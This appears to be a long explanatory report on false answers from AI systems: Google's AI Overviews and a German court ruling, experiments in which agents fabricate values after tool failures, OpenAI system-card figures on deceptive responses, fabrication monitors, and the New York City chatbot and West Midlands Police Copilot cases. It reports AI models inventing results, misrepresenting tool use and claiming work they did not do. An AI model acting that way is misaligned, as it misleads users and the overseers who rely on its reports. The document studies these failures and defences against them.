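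The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The 13.7% comes from Xu's trending queries, about half of which were about sport, so it may be far from the share for all searches. The 1% only illustrates what would happen if everyday questions were much easier than those in SimpleQA.

| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
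| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1% | 0.8 million |

The result varies about seventyfold, and neither input is known. Google handles so many searches that it is safe to conclude it produces a very large number of wrong overviews. The calculation counts an error about a festival's ticket seller the same as an error about a drug dose, and it does not measure how many readers believed what they read.

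### A check of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues avoided two of the problems with Oumi's test by using queries that were popular at the time and comparing each claim with the full text of the linked pages. Their 7,491 usable overviews contained 98,020 claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, sorted the claims, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 cases.

| Result | Share of claims |
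|---|---|
| A linked page supports the claim, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| No linked page contains the claim | 7.0% |
| A linked page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| The linked pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

Oumi found support for only 67% of claims in its February test. The harder questions may explain some of the difference, but using whole pages instead of passages probably matters too. If so, some of the unsupported answers in Oumi's test linked to the right page but the wrong paragraph.

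Although 89% of claims had support, only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, because the average overview contained about 13. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half the claims had support.

The figure of 11% for claims without clear support is likely too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of social media and video pages, so they could not confirm claims that came from them. If every doubtful claim in an overview that linked to such a page were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, which made accurate temperatures look false. Support was highest for health claims, at 94.8%.

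This method cannot detect unreliable pages, so it counts a claim copied faithfully from a joke as supported. Xu and colleagues also compared published credibility ratings for the websites. The sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results as a whole, but the top ordinary result was, on average, slightly more credible than the sites in the overview.

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. According to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*, the group rated AI Overviews and the related AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children, partly because of inaccurate information. Google disputed the report.

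### Two publishers and a scam they had no part in

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews contained accusations of fraud against two related Munich publishers. The publishers went to court, and the regional court's judgment of 28 May gives an unusually detailed account of what happened (LG München I, 2026).

The search combined the name of the publishers' online shop with *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes". In two searches six days apart, Google told users that the business lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, billed them for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place, and often changed its name to avoid identification. Google also advised victims on what to do.

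The search had returned a law firm's warning about a different business, which the overview listed as its first source. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with the businesses that the overview named, so the connection came from the model.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

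In court, Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. It also submitted reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. Some of the milder accusations may have come from such reviews, but the court found nothing in them about subscription traps or a link to the other businesses. It held that the overview was Google's own, self-contained statement, and that Google was not excused because users could check it. The judges added that Google could have compared the overview with its source pages.

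The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected the rest of the request, including a ban on the claim that the publishers worked with a certain partner, because the publishers had not shown this to be false. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability new, although the falsehood was ordinary. Earlier German case law required a search engine to act against other people's content only after someone reported an obvious violation.

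The order is an interim injunction, which a court can grant on less evidence than a full trial requires. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other businesses, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported it on 12 June.

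## Agents that invent answers when a tool returns bad data

Outsiders cannot check what text Google's model received before it wrote a wrong AI Overview. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the tools themselves, breaking them in a chosen way and comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. Several groups did this in 2026 with agents, which choose their own steps and tools. The agents often reported figures that no tool had returned. Error messages prevented many of these answers, but not all.

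### Breaking files, databases and a web server

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a small computer system at Carnegie Mellon University for agents to work in, which they describe in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. It had real files, access permissions and databases, as well as a local web server and a restricted command line. The agents had eight tools and 30 tasks, each requiring at least two tool calls. The researchers knew the right answer to every task and had designed a second way to reach it.

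In each run, one tool call was set up to fail in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, such as a timeout that went away half the time if the agent tried again. Others, such as a file the agent had no permission to read, lasted for the whole run. A final answer counted as fabricated if it contained wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

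Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault. The share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Llama also fabricated most often, in 25.9% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 least often, in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, in 62.9% of runs, but fabricated more than three times as often, in 19.0%.

The type of fault also made a large difference. The table shows six of the nine, with percentages for all four agents together.

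| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Garbled data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

With the partial-data fault, the tool returned only some of the data and gave no sign that the rest was missing. One agent was asked to total a company's revenue but received only half the rows. It reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Anyone who read only the answer would have thought the task had gone well.

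The 38.3% fabrication rate may understate the danger of partial data. In 84 runs the fault changed nothing, for instance because the tool returned only one row, and in a few others the agent never made the call that was set to fail. If every fabrication came from the remaining runs, their rate would be about 56%. However, the study doesn't report a fabrication rate for runs with working tools, so some of the wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes.

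In Kaynar and colleagues' study, fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. They conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation between runs came from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Silent ingestion

According to Kaynar and colleagues, the main cause of fabrication is "silent ingestion." The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and uses it in its answer, without repeating the tool call or mentioning a problem. They contrast this with the more obvious explanation, that an agent invents an answer after many failed attempts.

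The runs with partial or garbled data provide evidence for silent ingestion. The fault occurred in 609 of these runs, and in 554 of those (91%) the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. The agent fabricated an answer in 27.8% of those 554.

In the same study, agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs when they repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when they repeated it once or not at all. Runs with partial data raise the 20.7% figure, because a partial return never visibly fails and these runs all count as having no repeats. The difference therefore does not show that retrying makes agents more honest. When access was denied, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

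A more convincing experiment broke the same tool call in the same tasks and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. The difference between the rates for partial and unavailable data was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) and small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% and 33%).

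"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. The agent that reported $32,000 correctly added the rows it received, and a bookkeeper given half a ledger with no page numbers might do the same. The agent's mistake was claiming, without checking, that the total covered all rows.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

A tool failure is signalled if the tool's output indicates it, for example with an error code, and unsignalled if the output looks like a success. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the tool signalled denied permissions but returned partial data without indicating that it was incomplete.

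Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with 1,024 questions about fictional company records, such as a bank account's balance or a product's stock. The model had to call a tool, but the tool never returned a usable value, even on retries. The model could not find the answer any other way, so the only right response was to report the failure.

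Sethi and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a system prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. They called an answer dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or refused for a false reason, such as claiming that the model couldn't look up account balances when it had a tool to do so.

The main results are based on the 688 questions the tool was designed to answer. The model was dishonest on 14.10% of these, almost always by stating a value. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure.

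| What the tool returned | Status in the return | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | error | 0.0 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6 |
| A record without the requested field | ok | 14.0 |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1 |
| A record cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |

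Both studies found that models handle a tool failure better when the returned data indicates it. They tested different kinds of incomplete data, which would explain why their results differ so much. Sethi and colleagues cut the record off before the requested balance, so the model could see that it had no balance to report, and it answered dishonestly only 3.5% of the time. In the Carnegie Mellon runs, partial data such as half a revenue table still gave the model plenty of numbers to add up, and it fabricated answers 38.3% of the time.

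In the 45.3% figure, an answer also counts as a fabrication if it repeats the unusable content as though it were the value. "The current balance is [REDACTED]" would count, although it would mislead few customers. Sethi and colleagues do not say how many answers did this and how many gave an invented amount.

The studies had different results when tools reported failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest after an error under the main prompt, but agents in the Carnegie Mellon study fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs when they lacked permission and 13.2% when they needed to log in. The studies used different models and tasks. An agent that can try other tools after an error may pick up figures and build a wrong answer from them, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash had only one tool and one missing value.

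Sethi and colleagues tested three other models less fully, and the smaller ones produced unsupported values more often. The researchers used a larger Gemini model to label all the answers, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30.

### Missing images and broken browsers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that an error message is enough. It compares gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, with its predecessor o3. In one test, OpenAI asked both models questions that required a web browser, but the browsing tool was broken. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or the actions it took.

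OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a browsing test in which every call returns an error. If the earlier test of o3 worked the same way, o3 usually gave a deceptive answer even when the browsing tool returned errors.

In another test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The model again lacked information it needed to answer, though the cause was a missing image rather than a tool failure. The rate of deceptive responses was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5 described o3's deceptive responses as confident answers about images that did not exist.

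OpenAI attributes the improvement to training on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, in which it rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks it disabled the tools or made them return error codes, and in others it removed important content from the user's request. Rewarding these admissions reverses the usual incentive to guess, which exists because admitting ignorance normally earns no reward. The tests closely resembled the training, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of missing information.

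It also did not fully carry over to later models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this rule cannot say that the image is missing. An operator who requires a bare number, perhaps because other software will read it, could unintentionally cause the same problem.

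OpenAI also checked real ChatGPT conversations from tests before GPT-5.2's release and found deception in 1.6% of responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking. Deception here includes lying about what a tool returned or which tools ran, inventing citations, and claiming to work in the background. OpenAI did not publish separate figures for each type.

The 1.6% probably leaves out most cases where an agent uses bad data without noticing, because OpenAI relied on automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning. If an agent adds up half a table without noticing that the rest is missing, its reasoning matches its answer, so the monitor has no discrepancy to detect.

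### Giving up a correct answer

A model that already knows the answer might be expected to resist bad data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 models and three tools:

- A web search answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results so that they supported a wrong answer. For the question of who is Germany's chancellor, they named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.
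- A sub-agent, a second language model to which the first can delegate work, summarised research papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- A code executor ran programs that the model wrote to solve arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided the printed result by a factor of up to two and, in half the problems, also reversed its sign.

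They first asked each model the same questions without a tool. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right at least two times out of three. The last column of the table shows how often a model gave the corrupted answer to a question it could answer unaided. All figures are percentages averaged over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the corrupted answer, all questions | Adopted it, questions the model could answer unaided |
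|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The models' errors with the search tool are the easiest to excuse, because people give models a search engine to make up for training data that goes out of date, and here the relevant results had all been changed to support the same wrong answer. But the models also gave up correct answers in 53.9% of cases where the fact never changes. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the corrupted results.

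Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but accepted the tool's corrupted result on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. Models rejected corrupted results more often on addition than on logarithms or powers, and more often when the result had the wrong sign.

Six models adopted 40.2% of corrupted results when the results came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

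Some models reported a wrong number even when their reasoning mentioned a problem with it. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a corrupted result from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. One model never warned the user, and the other did in 6.9% of cases. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the wrong answers from search and code came with a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B.

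Yang and colleagues also tried the search task on four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6), which lost between 33% and 40% of their correct answers. The test had only 90 questions, so the differences between the four models mean little, but none of the losses was close to zero.

### When an agent would do better without the tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad data from a tool only reduces the tool's benefit or makes an agent perform worse than it would with no information at all. They ran the same agents with the same prompts while the tool returned sound evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. To create misleading evidence in the search tasks, they usually replaced the requested text with paragraphs from other pages.

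The main task, HotpotQA, requires the agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. Its F1 score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The other two tasks, checking claims and solving word problems with a calculator, are scored by the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Sound returns | No information | Misleading returns | Break-even share |
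|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

Misleading returns were worse than none in every case. The last column, which is not from the study, uses its scores to estimate how reliable a tool must be to be worth having. Suppose the tool returns sound evidence on a share $q$ of tasks and misleading evidence on the rest. If the agent scores $S$ with sound returns, $N$ with no information and $M$ with misleading returns, its average score with the tool is $qS + (1-q)M$. This is higher than $N$ when

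$$q > \frac{N - M}{S - M}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the threshold is 17.6/40.1, or 44%. For GPT-4o, the tool must be sound on at least 79% of tasks, because GPT-4o can answer more questions without it, and a bad tool can turn more of those correct answers into wrong ones. These thresholds apply only to a tool that misleads the agent throughout a task.

Agents recovered well from a single bad search result. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 44.8 when all the results were sound. Misleading text on the right subject, which gave a score of 9.5, was nearly as harmful as text from the wrong pages.

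An agent can score low without inventing an answer. With misleading returns, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 allowed steps, so it may often have run out before finding an answer. Both models in the table are old, and the GPT-4o test used only 100 questions.

### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can also report a tool's result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent ended by reporting a tool result although no tool had returned anything.

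Much of the fault was in the code around the model, which should run each tool before the model answers. Gurram's code let the model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The code stopped when it found the final answer, so the tool never ran and the user got the model's prediction of the result. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this code and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

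One common way to score an agent is to look for words from a reference text in its answer, but this can hide invented answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of 306 tasks right by this method, and 5.6% when Gurram checked which tools had run and whether the reported values came from them. The invented answers had passed because they mentioned the right city or event.

### A required status line

The easiest remedy is a change to the prompt. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer, and to use FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of the 688 questions (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

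Telling the model to check the tool's return without giving it a status to report worked less well, leaving 4.51% to 6.54% of answers dishonest. Sethi and colleagues think this is because the model was still told to answer and had no approved alternative. GPT-5.2's trouble with prompts that allow only an integer fits this explanation. The researchers also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks (software kits for building agents) and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure.

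Adding the status line to three of those prompts helped less. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the frameworks, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. With the line added, the rates for the other two prompts were 3.56% and 5.81%.

Every tool return in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Operators need to know how often the line makes a model reject good data, which Sethi and colleagues do not report. The instruction also lists most of the failures in the test, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. It does not mention a table with half its rows missing, and a model that has not noticed the gap would presumably write OK.

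Kaynar and colleagues found a similar weakness when they told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the agent lacked permission, but with partial data it barely changed, going from 38% to 40%. Letting the agents reason in writing before they acted helped more. Without that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

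### Checking answers against the tool returns

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that watches the agent and can send an answer back once for revision. It works in two parts. After any error, a second and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and may give the agent advice. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it as follows:

1. A program looks for the main values of the answer in the tool returns and objects if none of them is there.
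2. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the program calculates it again from the rows the agent received.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was asked.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4%. An earlier version, in which a language model simply judged whether the answer looked fabricated, often objected to correct answers. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. Using a program for most of the checking avoided this problem.

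The monitor helped least with partial data, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. For example, the program would check the $32,000 answer by adding up the same half of the rows, get the same total and accept it. The stronger model would not review the answer either, because it starts reviewing only after an error, and partial data produces none. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls to a run in which the agent took about 11 steps.

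Some monitors reduce wrong answers mainly by reducing the number of answers. Gurram tested one that stopped GPT-4o-mini from answering after repeated tool errors, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks, but the monitor blocked a third of all answers. Blocking the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37.1% of tasks.

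Rejecting bad data also forces the agent to rely on what it can do without it. Zhang and colleagues had agents repeat their searches and discard inconsistent results, which helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but made Llama 3.1 8B worse. Llama had scored only 2.9 on HotpotQA when given no information, so it could do little without search results.

Prompts and reliability labels only modestly reduced how often models gave up correct answers. Yang and colleagues told six models to make further tool calls when a tool's output conflicted with what they knew. The share of corrupted answers the models adopted fell from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code executor, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Labelling the corrupted search results as low-reliability lowered the search figure to 70.3%, but a real search engine would first have to identify the unreliable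 results.

Operators can also change the tools to signal failures that would otherwise reach the model without warning. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. A database tool could, for example, report how many rows it found and how many it returned, and raise an error if the numbers differ. That would have given the agent with half the revenue table a reason to look for the rest. This works only for faults that a program can recognise, such as a missing row or an empty field. It would not catch a wrong revenue figure in a complete, well-formed record.

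## New York City's business chatbot and West Midlands Police's use of Copilot

Outside controlled experiments, there may be no record of what a model received before it gave a wrong answer. Two public bodies, New York City's government and West Midlands Police in England, have had to answer for false outputs from applications that use Microsoft's AI services. New York's chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city. Microsoft's assistant Copilot described a football match that never took place, and West Midlands Police included the match in a paper about whether to keep an Israeli club's fans out of a stadium.

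### Illegal advice from an official website

In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched a chatbot for people starting or running a business in New York. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The city said the chatbot would give users information from more than 2,000 city web pages.

The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. One question was whether buildings had to accept Section 8 vouchers, which are federal rent subsidies for low-income tenants. The chatbot answered no, but New York landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live. Quartz found the rule on the city's own website, listed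 there as dating from 2008.

Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then ran her own tests and found more errors. The table combines her results with The Markup's.

| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords can refuse them | Illegal, with an exception for some small buildings |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse it | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash |
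| Rent | There is no limit on what a landlord can charge | Many homes are rent-stabilised |
| Lockouts | A landlord can lock out a tenant | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Tips | An employer can take them | Illegal, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Shift changes | No rules on informing staff | Rules exist |
| Funeral prices | A funeral home can conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission forbids this |

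The answer about vouchers is discriminatory, because the law protects tenants who pay with them. The answer about cash is close to discriminatory, because the city council passed the law on cash payments to prevent discrimination against customers without bank accounts. The other answers are false legal advice that could hurt any worker, tenant or customer.

The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A chatbot that was right half the time would give ten wrong answers in a row in only about one in 1,000 such tests. Even one that was right 26% of the time would do so in only 5% of tests, so the chatbot's rate of correct answers was probably below 26%. This calculation treats the ten answers as independent. If the application stored its first answer and reused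 it for identical questions, the ten errors could be one error repeated.

It is unclear whether any landlord acted on the advice. Andrew Rigie, who runs an association of New York restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen errors himself.

### Retrieval, reading or generation?

The city said it was identifying the problems but did not publish a cause. Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role in building the chatbot. An application like this can fail when it searches for relevant pages, when the model reads them or when the model writes the answer. The wrong answers contain a few clues about which step failed.

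Retrieval may have missed the right page, or the collection may not have included it. The chatbot drew on pages for businesses, and a different city department could have published the rule about vouchers. Three of the wrong answers, on rent, cash and shift changes, were that no rule existed. A model could easily produce such an answer if it received no passage about a rule and treated that as evidence that there wasn't one. The search would have failed without any error message, much like the broken tools that returned empty results in the experiments.

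An outdated page could explain the answer about cash, since that law was fairly recent. It is unlikely to explain the answer about vouchers, because that rule was more than 15 years old.

The model could also have received the right page and misread it. The rule on vouchers has an exception, and a passage that described only the exception would make "no" look like a reasonable answer.

Or the model may have answered from what it learned in training. US federal law does not generally require private landlords to accept vouchers or shops to accept cash. It also does not cap private rents or require employers to give notice of shift changes. An answer based on typical American material would therefore be wrong in New York on all four subjects. This explanation works less well for tips and funeral prices, where the chatbot also contradicted federal rules.

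The city advised users to check the chatbot's answers against its links, but The Markup found that it often provided none. When a link is missing, the model may have answered without a relevant passage, or the application may have found a page and failed to display the link. As with Google's AI Overviews, how to fix a wrong answer depends on whether a page supports it.

An engineer with access to the application could have settled much of this by reading the passages the model received for one of the ten voucher questions. If the passages contained the rule, the model failed to apply it correctly, and the city could fix that with a better model or clearer passages. If the rule was missing, retrieval failed, and the model also failed by answering anyway. The city could fix that by adding pages and having the chatbot decline to answer when retrieval returns nothing relevant.

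### Disclaimers, repairs and a shutdown

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, told The Markup that the chatbot was a pilot and had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". The city did not say how it knew the answers were accurate. At a panel earlier in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the lawsuit that followed when Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, and said "That can't happen to government".

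Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, The Markup's follow-up the next week, reports that the city first replaced a small note on the web page, which said the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new, more prominent warning said that the chatbot was a beta product and that its responses should not be used as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city had apparently put the warning on the page but not in the text that the model received.

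The follow-up also shows how hard it is to test a product that its operator may be changing. A lawyer for tenants asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord did not make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. The Markup then asked the question twice in the same words and got two answers that differed greatly from the one the lawyer received. One included a statement that the chatbot was "not a lawyer", which the reporters had not seen before. This new wording suggests that someone had edited the system prompt or another part of the application, although random variation could explain the other differences between the answers.

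The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money while the city faced a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it is unclear. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

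### A match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 without its supporters in the stadium. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group had decided, on police advice, to give them no tickets.

In a paper for the group, West Midlands Police said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, read the passage to MPs and told them that West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos that day and that Maccabi's last visit to the UK had been to Chelsea.

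The chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), later told the committee in a letter that the match got into the paper after an intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed the result to the silver commander, who planned the operation, and then presented it to the gold commander's first planning meeting. The next table lists these steps alongside the police's decisions about the fans, using Guildford's letter and the findings of the inspectorate and the committee.

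| Date in 2025 | The false match | The decision about fans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Copilot produces it, and the manager emails it to the silver commander | Police plan to admit the fans |
| 17 September | The manager includes it in a briefing to the gold meeting | Police still plan to admit them |
| 1 October | No known role | Police change their position after talking to Dutch police |
| 16 October | Police do not mention it in their oral briefing | The advisory group decides on no tickets |
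| 24 October | It appears in the police's written paper, dated the day before | The group reconsiders, and the ban stands |

Nobody caught the error in the seven weeks between the search and the paper. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's evidence for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the material in the paper had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing it. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

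A phone call to the Metropolitan Police might have exposed the error. Lord Mann said that if Maccabi's fans had visited London two years earlier, he would have expected the police to ask that force how the fans behaved. The national football policing database had no entry about Maccabi playing in Britain, but police file match reports there only when something notable happens, so the missing entry would not have exposed the error.

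### What Copilot returned

Guildford's letter, Cooke's letter and the committee's final report all omit both the question the manager typed and Copilot's full reply. The closest substitute is the wording of the police paper, which added that the match "marked Maccabi Tel Aviv's last competitive appearance on UK soil to date".

Microsoft could not replicate the error, according to Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report*. The company said Copilot combines several web sources into one response with linked citations and encourages users to review them. The published accounts do not mention any such links in the September reply, but if it had them, the manager could have checked them.

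A police employee interviewed by Cooke's inspectors described the error as "an AI hallucination". That may well be right, but it isn't based on an examination of Copilot. Lord Mann thought that Maccabi were playing a Ukrainian team on the day West Ham played Olympiacos, so the model might have merged two real fixtures from the same results page. It could also have invented the match without any source, or repeated another website's mistake. Only the last would be a bad tool return rather than a hallucination.

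### Two wrong explanations

The police gave Parliament two other explanations before they confirmed the use of Copilot. On 1 December 2025, Guildford attributed the false match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had found the match through Google (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When the chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, Guildford replied that, as he understood it, the officer "just did a Google search". A football officer had also searched Google, which may be how this explanation arose.

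Guildford learned of the Copilot search on 9 January and wrote to correct his evidence three days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, because staff had not told him about the search before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The force had not authorised the use of Copilot and, according to a statement to the House of Commons about the report (Parallel Parliament, 2026), was still considering whether to use AI at the time.

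An employee who uses an unauthorised tool has a reason not to mention it, and the force had no reason to keep records of a tool that was not officially in use. If Cooke's inspectors had not interviewed the employee who named Copilot, the case might still be recorded as a careless Google search.

### False claims about Amsterdam

The false match was one of eight inaccuracies in the police paper that Cooke listed. The other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

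| Police claim | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were on duty over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | Police had conflated several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
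| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven errors exaggerated the disorder or the fans' part in it. Cooke attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He didn't dispute that there was serious disorder or that some fans took part.

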